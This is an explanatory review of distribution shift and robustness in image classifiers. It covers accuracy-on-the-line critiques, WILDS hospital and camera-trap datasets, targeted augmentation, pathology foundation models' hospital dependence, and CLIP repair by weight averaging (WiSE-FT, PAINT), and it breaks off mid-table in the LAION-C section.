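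Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a straight line may mean the benchmark lacks the kind of shift that would expose a model's shortcuts. If so, the line doesn't show that developers can improve performance under a shift simply by raising standard accuracy. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not everywhere else. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis.

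Suppose half of the patients in every test have a collapsed lung. At the training hospital, 90% of patients with a collapsed lung have a tube, as do 10% of the others. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of two invented classifiers.

| What the classifier uses | Training hospital | Second hospital with the same practices | Emergency ward, before treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tube | 90 | 90 | 50 |
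| The lung | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A test at the second hospital would show accuracy on the line, and the classifier that relies on tubes would score highest. In the emergency ward, no patient has a tube yet, so this classifier labels every patient healthy. A benchmark can reveal this shortcut only if the shift makes relying on tubes harmful, and under such a shift, higher standard accuracy no longer reliably goes with higher accuracy on the shifted data.

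Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues report that most leading benchmarks show accuracy on the line, and conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a method removes shortcuts. For better tests, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual associations. The same benchmarks can still be useful for other purposes. For example, a set of foggy photographs can show how well a network handles fog, even if all networks lie on one line.

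*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, even without a shortcut, noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to inspect the training data as well as to look for a shortcut.

A benchmark can also hide a harmful shortcut in its average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset s of a chosen size S on which the models with higher standard accuracy do worse:

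$$\min_{s}\; \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}},\, \mathrm{acc}_{s}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |s| = S$$

There are too many subsets to try them all, so the program gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation below about −0.3.

| Shifted test data | Images | Largest subset with a reversed trend |
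|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 |

A search for negative correlations might find them by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked the subsets on models not used to select them. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and subsets of the most often misclassified images showed only a weak one, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversed trend. The search does not always find a large subset, and the one for sketches was small. The vision models ranged from VGG, an older convolutional design, to vision transformers, so the results do not directly cover the largest recent models.

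Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line can result from pooling dissimilar images. On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the whole set but −0.60 for the subset of 55,000. These figures give the direction of the trend but not the size of the differences in accuracy. The subset makes up 77% of the images, so if a model with higher standard accuracy scored 2 points lower on it than another model, it would need to score about 6.7 points higher on the remaining 23% to match the other model overall. A hospital whose patients mostly resembled those in the subset would then get less accurate results from the model with the higher standard score.

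## New hospitals and new camera sites: targeted augmentation on field data

Hospitals and wildlife projects can face a natural shift each time they use a classifier somewhere new. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets in which a change of place, time or source clearly lowers a model's performance. They left out shifts that did little damage, such as one between driving scenes from different locations. The collection therefore shows how much a new site can lower performance, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

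### Five hospitals and 323 cameras

Camelyon17 contains 50 slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Laboratories stain such tissue to make the cells visible, and the resulting colours differ between hospitals. Each example is a small patch cut from a slide, and the task is to detect whether its centre contains tumour. iWildCam contains photographs from camera traps, which take pictures when an animal's heat or movement triggers them. The task is to name the species in each photograph or recognise that there is no animal, which is the case in about a third of them.

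| | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 302,436 patches from three hospitals | 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras |
| Validation at new sites | 34,904 patches from a fourth hospital | 14,961 photographs from 32 cameras |
| Test at new sites | 85,054 patches from a fifth hospital | 42,791 photographs from 48 cameras |
| Test at familiar sites | 33,560 patches from the training slides | 8,154 photographs from training cameras, on other days |

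Half the patches in each Camelyon17 set contain tumour, so plain accuracy is a reasonable measure. For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues use macro F1, because the rarest species are often the most important to monitor. The F1 score of a species combines missed animals and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of photographs of the species that the classifier labels correctly, FP is the number of other photographs it wrongly assigns to the species, and FN is the number of photographs of the species it misses. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all species. Suppose there are 90 photographs of impalas and 10 of ocelots, and a classifier labels them all as impalas. Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is 0.95 for impalas and 0 for ocelots, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

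### The gap, and three methods that did not close it

Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with three methods that use the site of each training image:

- CORAL penalises differences between sites in the means and covariances of the network's last-layer features.
- IRM penalises features for which the best final layer would differ from site to site.
- Group DRO concentrates on whichever training site currently has the highest loss.

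The table gives accuracy for Camelyon17 and macro F1 for iWildCam, both in percent.

| Training | Camelyon17, familiar | Camelyon17, new | iWildCam, familiar | iWildCam, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 70.3 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 59.5 | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 15.1 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 68.4 | 37.5 | 23.9 |

With ordinary training, accuracy on Camelyon17 fell by 23 points at the new hospital. The test patches from the familiar hospitals come from the same slides as the training patches, so part of this drop may be due to new patients rather than the new hospital. On iWildCam, macro F1 fell by 16 points but accuracy by only 4, from 75.7% to 71.6%, which suggests that much of the loss is on rarer species.

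As with ImageNetV2, accuracy might fall on images from a new hospital because they are harder to classify. Koh and colleagues checked this for Camelyon17 by moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so a network can learn to classify much of this hospital's tissue. The gain of about 12 points from a single labelled slide is also encouraging for repair.

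Only CORAL on iWildCam beat ordinary training, and by less than two points. One reason is that the methods were mostly designed for other problems. CORAL was meant for developers who already have unlabelled images from the new site, and Group DRO for groups that are all present in training but change in size. The comparison also slightly favours ordinary training, because Koh and colleagues tuned the main settings for it and reused them for the other methods. But on Camelyon17 the weakest penalty they tried worked best in tuning for both CORAL and IRM, so there was little sign that a stronger one would have helped.

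### Features worth keeping and features worth scrambling

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. Methods that make a network ignore every difference between sites also discard differences that help it. Gao and colleagues classify an image's features by two criteria.

| | Differs between sites | Does not depend on the site |
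|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict the label | Habitat, tumour features linked to cancer stage | The animal itself |
| Does not help at new sites | Arrangement of trees, stain colour | Direction the animal faces |

Habitat helps identify an animal that is blurred, distant or half hidden, as many are in these photographs. For example, a large grey shape in a Guatemalan forest is very unlikely to be an African elephant. In Camelyon17, the stage of a patient's cancer affects how tumour tissue looks, and the mix of stages differs between the training hospitals. Nearly half the patients at one had later-stage cancer, while most at the other two had an earlier stage.

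Generic augmentation, such as flipping a picture, changes only the features in the bottom right of the table. A targeted augmentation randomises only those in the bottom left.

### Pasting animals and changing stains

For iWildCam, the targeted augmentation is a form of copy-paste:

1. It cuts the animal out of a training photograph, using a mask that marks the animal's pixels.
2. It finds the training cameras that have photographed the same species.
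3. It picks a random empty photograph from one of these cameras and pastes the animal onto it.

The second step is meant to preserve the habitat, since cameras that have recorded impala are usually in similar landscapes. To check this, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues pasted animals only onto backgrounds from the same country, and macro F1 barely changed (36.7% against 36.5%).

For Camelyon17, they used stain colour jitter, which other researchers had developed for tissue slides in 2018. A stain absorbs light, so the logarithm of a pixel's brightness shows how much stain is present. If x is the pixel's colour and M a fixed matrix that describes the colour of each stain, the augmentation calculates the amounts S, changes them slightly, and converts them back:

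$$S = -\log(x)\,M^{-1}, \qquad x' = \exp\!\big(-(\alpha S + \beta)\,M\big)$$

The random number α stays close to 1, and β stays close to 0. With a single stain and M = 1, a dark cell nucleus with a brightness of 0.50 has S = 0.69, and paler tissue with a brightness of 0.90 has S = 0.11. If α is 1.1 and β is 0.05, the brightness of the nucleus falls to 0.44 and that of the paler tissue to 0.85, as might happen at a laboratory that stains more heavily. The nucleus still stands out and keeps its shape.

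### Why few sites mislead a network

A simple linear model explains why more photographs from the same cameras may not help. Each site has useful attributes, such as habitat, and spurious ones, such as the arrangement of trees. Across all possible sites the two are unrelated. The correct output y depends on the object and on the site's useful attributes:

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}^{\top}\,x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{useful}}^{\top}\,\mu_{\text{useful}} + \text{noise}$$

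The model receives only noisy versions of the attributes μ. Suppose the one training site has a habitat value of 1 and a tree value of 1, and the correct output is twice the habitat value. With very little noise, least squares gives each feature a weight of about 1, so the output at this site is 2, which is correct. At a new site with habitat 1 and trees −1, the output is 0 instead of 2. A million more pictures from the first site would not reveal the mistake, but pictures from a few more sites would.

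Randomising the tree value during training removes its connection with the output, so the model gives habitat nearly the full weight of 2. Randomising habitat as well leaves the model unable to use either.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues prove general versions of these statements for D training sites and p site-dependent features, assuming unlimited images from each site. They measure how much a model's squared error at new sites exceeds that of the best possible model. C is this extra error for a model that ignores all site-dependent features. The last column applies their formulas to 200 sites and 505 features, of which 5 are useful, with site attributes that vary ten times as much as the noise.

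| Training | Extra error at new sites | With 200 sites |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation, or generic augmentation | At least C(1 − D/p) | At least 0.60 C |
| All site-dependent features randomised | C | C |
| Targeted augmentation | Falls roughly as (log D)/D | At most 0.07 C |

With targeted augmentation, the number of sites needed depends on the 5 useful features, not all 505. In simulations with limited data, generic augmentation helped by stopping the model from memorising individual examples, but targeted augmentation still performed much better with fewer than 1,000 sites.

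The theory assumes that someone can randomise all the spurious features and no others. It explains why knowing which features are spurious is valuable, but not how to identify them.

### Gains at new sites

The next table uses the same measures as before. RandAugment applies randomly chosen image operations, and LISA mixes images of the same class from different sites.

| Training | Camelyon17, familiar | Camelyon17, new | iWildCam, familiar | iWildCam, new |
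|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 89.3 | 65.2 | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| RandAugment | 94.9 | 75.3 | 48.9 | 33.3 |
| CutMix | 84.7 | 60.9 | 45.2 | 28.4 |
| LISA | 91.0 | 73.6 | 45.4 | 29.6 |
| Targeted | 96.7 | 90.5 | 50.2 | 36.5 |

Targeted augmentation gave the best results in every column. On Camelyon17, it reduced the gap between familiar and new hospitals from 24 points to 6, so stain colour accounts for most of the gap. On iWildCam, the gap shrank only from 16 points to 14, although performance rose at both familiar and new sites. Copy-paste also gave the network effective robustness, meaning that it performed better at new sites than its performance at familiar sites would predict, whereas generic augmentation did not.

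Gao, Sagawa and colleagues then tested whether keeping the habitat matters. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera raised the score at new sites from 30.2% to 34.7%, and choosing cameras in suitable habitats added another 1.8 points, so most of the gain does not require the right habitat. Matching the location had a larger effect in a third dataset, of bird calls recorded by new microphones. Mixing calls into recordings from any region raised macro F1 from 27.8% to 33.7%, and using only recordings from the same region raised it to 37.8%.

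Randomising everything does better than no augmentation in these experiments, although it does worse in the linear model with unlimited data. This result fits the simulations with limited data, where randomising everything also helped when there were few sites.

Starting from a large pretrained model mattered more than augmentation. When Gao, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large vision-language model, it reached 96.0% at the new hospital without targeted augmentation. Stain jitter raised this to 97.1%, and copy-paste raised CLIP's macro F1 on iWildCam from 43.5% to 45.5%. Targeted augmentation helped CLIP much less than it helped the smaller networks.

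### What someone has to know in advance

Pathologists have long known that stains differ, and Koh and colleagues had already noted that stain augmentation could close the gap on a similar dataset. They planned a separate leaderboard for methods that use colour-specific techniques because they wanted to test general ones. The 90.5% result therefore came from applying a known remedy to a problem whose cause was also known. If a hospital's slides differed in thickness or focus, someone would have to identify that cause and then use a different augmentation.

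The choice of test hospital probably helped too. Koh and colleagues picked the hospital whose patches looked most different from those of the others, so colour may matter more in this test than it would at a typical hospital.

Copy-paste needs a mask for every animal, and the masks came from detection software trained on a lot of other wildlife data. Koh and colleagues had deliberately kept this software out of their own baselines, so some of the gain on iWildCam may come from extra information that the competing methods lacked. A team without such a detector would have to outline animals by hand.

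### Different results from the same training

Accuracy on Camelyon17 varies widely even when only the random starting weights and the order of the training images change. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, accuracy after ordinary training had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten runs. If a researcher trained one network with each of two equally good methods, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 points, so one method could easily look much better by chance. Averaging ten runs of each method reduces that standard deviation to about 3 points, and Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs in every submission.

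Averaging over training runs makes a comparison of methods fair, but a hospital installs the network from a single run. Accuracy varied much less between runs at the validation hospital than at the test hospital, and Koh and colleagues found that validation accuracy did not reliably predict which runs would do well at the test hospital.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues trained 20 networks per method, so chance cannot explain stain jitter's 15-point lead over RandAugment. Their standard errors imply that accuracy varied between individual networks by about 12 points without augmentation and 4 points with stain jitter. The smaller spread may be as valuable to a hospital as the higher average, though a stain-jitter network 4 points below average would still misclassify about one patch in seven.

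### Hospital signatures in large pathology models

Many pathology systems now build on foundation models, large networks pretrained on huge collections of slides, mostly without labels. The model turns each patch of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding, and developers train a small classifier on these embeddings. In principle, pretraining on such varied slides could remove the system's dependence on which hospital a slide comes from.

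de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index:

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

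If a patch typically has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 30/40, or 0.75, which means the centre shapes the embeddings more than the disease does. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2. Newer versions were not always better, since Phikon scored 0.84 and its successor 0.74.

This dependence also led to errors. For misclassified breast and colon patches, De Jong and colleagues checked which centres the neighbours behind the wrong answer came from. With five centres, a fifth of these neighbours should come from the patch's own centre by chance. For Phikon's successor, the closest ones came from that centre in more than 95% of cases.

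In a larger, later study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on their benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 28 types of tissue and disease from 34 centres. All 20 had robustness deficits. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that a slide's hospital could be predicted from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

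### What reduced the dependence

Models trained on more data tended to be more robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 from Kömen and colleagues. Models trained on text reports as well as images also did better. Aignostics, a pathology company, reports in *Atlas 2* (2026) that its own models are the most robust of those it compared. Several of PathoROB's creators work there, so a test by an outside group would be stronger evidence.

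Developers can also correct a model's inputs or outputs without retraining it. Kömen and colleagues tried stain normalisation, which gives all slides similar colours, and batch correction, which removes differences between centres from the embeddings. These methods reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors, but even combining them did not eliminate it.

Another option is to penalize the small classifier during training for sensitivity to technical differences, as *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) does. In tests with eight foundation models and 27,042 slides, this made the classifiers substantially more robust and also more accurate.

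Augmentation can also help foundation models. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights on strongly altered images, and the resulting models showed fewer signs of dataset-specific information.

The clearest recent gains come from *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). Contrastive training pulls a model's embeddings of matching images together and pushes the others apart. This fine-tuning raised the PathoROB robustness index of every model tested by 0.05 to 0.37, with the largest gains on Camelyon data. Most models ended up near 0.9, so those that started lowest gained most. A measure of how well the embeddings separate tissue types changed comparatively little, though it fell for every model on one dataset.

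A higher index is not always an improvement, because every similarity between slides from one centre counts as a fault. Some of that similarity may come from the patients, as with the later-stage cancers at one Camelyon17 hospital. Developers therefore need to check a more robust model's diagnoses on data from a hospital not used in training or tuning. According to *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026), many studies still test pathology models on data from a single institution.

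## Repairing pretrained models by averaging weights: WiSE-FT and PAINT

The CLIP model that Gao, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned did better at new sites than any of the smaller networks they trained, both on the tissue slides and on the wildlife photographs. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) learns from captioned pictures instead of a fixed list of labels. Repairing such a model is a different problem because it already works on many kinds of image, and fine-tuning can take that ability away. WiSE-FT and PAINT limit the loss by averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

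### How CLIP classifies from captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder g that turns an image into a list of numbers and a text encoder h that turns a text into a list of the same length. During training, the program compares every image in a batch with every text and adjusts both encoders so that each image's list is more similar to its own text's list than to the others.

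To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a lemon". CLIP then chooses the label whose caption is most similar to the picture x:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_j \; g(x)\cdot h(s_j)$$

Here sⱼ is the caption for label j, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the picture gives (0.8, 0.6), the "lemon" caption (0.6, 0.8), and the "tennis ball" caption (1, 0). The similarities are 0.96 for "lemon" and 0.80 for "tennis ball", so CLIP predicts "lemon".

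The caption lists serve as the last layer's weights, so adding a label takes only a new caption. CLIP needs no labelled examples of the task. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

### CLIP above the line

Effective robustness is accuracy on shifted images beyond what standard accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues had found that no training technique gave it consistently. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) describes zero-shot CLIP as the first method to achieve it across five natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings of ImageNet classes.

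CLIP scored 76.6% on ImageNet, about the same as a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs, and 70.5% on ImageNetV2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to older models predicts 64.8% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness was about 5.7 points. The 2020 models trained on extra data had reached about 2 points. CLIP also scored 77.7% on ImageNet-A, a test set designed so that a ResNet-50 gets almost nothing right.

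Zero-shot CLIP still does poorly on some tasks. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) report in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* that it classifies handwritten digits less accurately than logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, applied to raw pixels. A developer with such a task will want to fine-tune the model.

### What fine-tuning gains and loses

When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights on ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy on the five shifts fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Accuracy rose only on ImageNetV2, from 70.5% to 76.8%. But the old line predicts 75.5% there for the fine-tuned model, so effective robustness fell from 5.7 points to 1.3.

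The loss of accuracy under shift depended on the fine-tuning settings, even when they gave similar accuracy on ImageNet. For a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. A developer with only ordinary test images could not have known which learning rate would be more accurate under shift.

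*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) argues that the loss occurs because fine-tuning changes the network's features more for inputs like the new training data than for other inputs. A small example shows how this can cause errors. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has already set b₁ = b₂ = 1, the last layer starts at v = 0 because the task is new, and x₂ is 0 in every fine-tuning example.

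- If only v changes, it rises to 1, and the network is correct for every input.
- If all the weights change together in very small steps, v ends at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27, while b₂ stays at 1. The product of v and b₁ is 1, so every fine-tuning example is correct. But an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 now gives 0.79 instead of 1.

Kumar and colleagues recommend training the last layer first and then fine-tuning all layers. In the example, the second stage would have nothing left to correct. In their experiments, this order gave better accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data than fine-tuning all layers from the start.

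A badly initialised last layer cannot fully explain the damage to CLIP, because Wortsman and colleagues started from the caption-based layer, which already worked well. Their results do fit the idea that changed features cause much of the damage. Tuning only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged, gave 85.2% on ImageNet and 72.6% on the shifts, where it was just 0.8 points below zero-shot CLIP.

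### WiSE-FT

Their own remedy, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), needs no change to the fine-tuning. If θ₀ is the list of all weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ the list after it, the final weights are

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The mixing coefficient α is a number from 0 to 1. If fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.40 to 0.60, then α = 0.25 sets that weight to 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45. A few lines of code do the same for every weight. The table shows accuracy in percent for different values of α.

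| α | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifts | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 60.9 | 89.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 64.6 | 90.3 | 81.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 64.7 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 71.1 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 | 78.8 | 62.5 | 86.1 | 75.2 | 68.1 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 57.9 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 63.3 |

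The averaged model with α = 0.5 scores 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifts, and it beats both of the models it was made from on all six test sets. Tossing a coin for each image to decide which of those two models answers would score halfway between them, at 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifts.

Accuracy on the shifts peaks at an α of about 0.35 and accuracy on ImageNet at 0.6 to 0.7, but the curves are fairly flat. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift, and using the best α instead raises average accuracy on the shifts by only half a point. A team with no labelled examples of the shift for tuning α therefore gives up little accuracy by using 0.5. The best value varies between models, however. For a transformer pretrained on 300 million Google images, Wortsman and colleagues report a gain of 2.2 points under shift at α = 0.8, with almost no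 loss on ImageNet.

WiSE-FT also helped on two of the field datasets in WILDS. With α = 0.5, it outperformed ordinary fine-tuning under shift by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 points on iWildCam, while performance on the ordinary test data fell by at most 0.3 points. Zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on both datasets, so the old weights helped even where the old model performed poorly.

### Why an average of two networks works

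Averaging the weights of two networks usually destroys them. Take two tiny networks that both return their input:

$$A(x) = 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad B(x) = -1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

Networks A and B differ only in the order of their two hidden units. The first unit's incoming weight is 1 in A and −1 in B, which average to 0. Every other weight also averages to 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Averaging larger networks trained from separate random starts also fails, producing a network that does no better than guessing.

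Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so each unit keeps roughly its old role. In earlier experiments, the error often stayed low along the straight line between the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same start. Wortsman and colleagues observed something similar between CLIP and its fine-tuned version, but they say a full explanation is still an open problem.

Weight averaging is easier to understand when only the last layer changes, because the scores are linear in that layer's weights. Averaging the weights is then exactly the same as averaging the two models' scores. The models make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. Suppose zero-shot CLIP scores "lemon" 3 points above "tennis ball" for a pencil drawing of a lemon, and the fine-tuned model scores "tennis ball" 1 point above "lemon". The average still favours "lemon" by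 1 point. On ordinary photographs, the fine-tuned model is usually more confident, so it more often determines the answer.

Averaging weights produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original, whereas the combined predictions that You and colleagues tried need both the old and the repaired network.

### PAINT: patching weak tasks

WiSE-FT tries to make a model better at its main task without losing robustness. Ilharco and colleagues use the same formula for something closer to repair. Their method, PAINT (patching with interpolation), improves a model on a task it does badly while preserving its accuracy on tasks it already does well. It has two steps:

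1. Fine-tune the model on the weak task. The caption-based last layer stays frozen, so the model can still classify anything that someone can describe in words.
2. Average the weights before and after fine-tuning, using the α that gives the highest average accuracy on validation images from the weak task and from a task to preserve.

In a hypothetical example, a team patches a model that reads house numbers badly, while trying to preserve its accuracy on ImageNet. These are the validation accuracies, in percent:

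| α | House numbers | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 |
| 0.5 | 92.0 | 75.4 | 83.7 |
| 1 | 96.0 | 66.0 | 81.0 |

With PAINT's choice of α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning had moved from −0.20 to 0.10 becomes −0.05. Two separate models, each the best for its own task, would average (96 + 76)/2 = 86%, so the single model for both tasks scores 2.3 points lower. Ilharco and colleagues call this gap the accuracy distance to optimal. They found that it shrinks as models grow, probably because fine-tuning changes the weights of a large model relatively little.

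PAINT raised a large CLIP model's accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points on nine tasks, including traffic signs, textures, satellite images, handwritten digits and house numbers, and lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by less than one point. Stopping fine-tuning early, penalising movement away from the original weights or lowering the learning rate could reach the same balance between old and new tasks. However, these methods require a new fine-tuning run for every balance a developer wants to try, whereas PAINT's mixing coefficient α can be changed after fine-tuning.

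PAINT can also patch a single model for several tasks. Fine-tuning on all nine tasks together before averaging the weights produced a model within half a point of a set of specialised models. When a small CLIP model was fine-tuned on the tasks one after another, plain fine-tuning left it 4.6 points below its original average score, while PAINT, which averaged the weights after each task, left it 11 points above.

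Some patches improved accuracy on data that wasn't used to make them. Patching on half the classes of a satellite dataset raised accuracy on the other half by 7.3 points. Another patch dealt with typographic attacks, in which words placed in a picture cause CLIP to misidentify the object shown. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures with words added by a program, and accuracy on real-world attacks rose by 41 points. Simulation worked here because the cause was known and easy to imitate, as stain colour was in the hospital slides.

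PAINT needs far more data than the repair methods in earlier sections. Those methods often used 1,000 failures or fewer, while Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned for 2,000 steps of 128 labelled images each. Most of the nine tasks also involve new sets of labels, rather than familiar objects under fog or a new scanner. PAINT may also cause more regression faults on ImageNet than the small drawdown suggests.

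Weight averaging has since spread beyond images. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages an early and a late version of a language model from the same fine-tuning run. The late version is more likely to solve a mathematics problem in a single attempt, but the early one gives more varied answers, so at least one of several attempts is more likely to be right. Averaging the two is meant to keep both advantages.

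### Whether CLIP had already seen the shift

WiSE-FT and PAINT can only preserve robustness that pretraining has supplied, so the source of that robustness matters. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of it: the number of training images, their variety, the use of text during training, the use of text for classification, and the contrastive loss. The variety of the training images was the main cause, and the other four contributed little or nothing. They also built a version of ImageNet with the original Flickr captions, which lets researchers study the effect of captions while keeping the images the same.

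Varied training data could help in two ways. A network that has learned from many kinds of picture may cope better with an unfamiliar one, or its training data may include pictures like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tried to separate these explanations using LAION-400M, the web dataset behind an open version of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch images, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no similar picture in its training data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

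That correlation does not prove that CLIP depends on similar images, because a typical drawing of a lemon is both easier to recognise and more common on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity s between two pictures by comparing the lists of numbers that a CLIP image encoder gives for them. For each test image t, they removed every web image x that was more similar to t than the closest ImageNet training image:

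$$\text{remove } x \quad \text{if} \quad s(t,x) \;>\; \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

If the ImageNet picture most similar to a test sketch has a similarity of 0.60, and three web images have similarities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50 to that sketch, the first two web images are removed and the third is kept. The remaining web data are then no more similar to the test images than ImageNet is.

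Accuracy fell somewhat on some benchmarks, but CLIP's overall performance stayed high, so near-copies of the test images cannot explain most of its robustness. In another experiment, the researchers kept only the 100 million images most like six common benchmarks, a quarter of the dataset. CLIP performed about as well when trained on these images alone. Much of the web data therefore adds little on these tests.

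Removing the closest images still leaves many other drawings in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a second study led by Mayilvahanan, removes whole visual styles instead. Li and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that test sets defined by style overlap with LAION-400M and so are not a shift for models trained on it. The two results are compatible. CLIP does not need a near-copy of a particular sketch, but it may well need to have seen sketches. For a hospital, CLIP's results on drawings would then be weak evidence of how it will handle a type of scan that is rare on the web.

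### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

The same problem affects the older synthetic corruptions, since blurred and compressed pictures are common on the web. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to contain distortions that a model is unlikely to have met:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour.
- Stickers covers the picture with small patches cut from other photographs.
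- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

LAION-C applies its distortions at five levels of severity to ImageNet validation photographs, sorted into 16 broad classes such as "bird" and "boat". The Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower for more similar sets of images, was about 70 between LAION-C and the web data, and about 40 between ImageNet-C and the web data.

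They also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score about 6%.

| | Ordinary ImageNet | LAION-C average | Glitched | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 19.9 | 20.8 | 7.0 |
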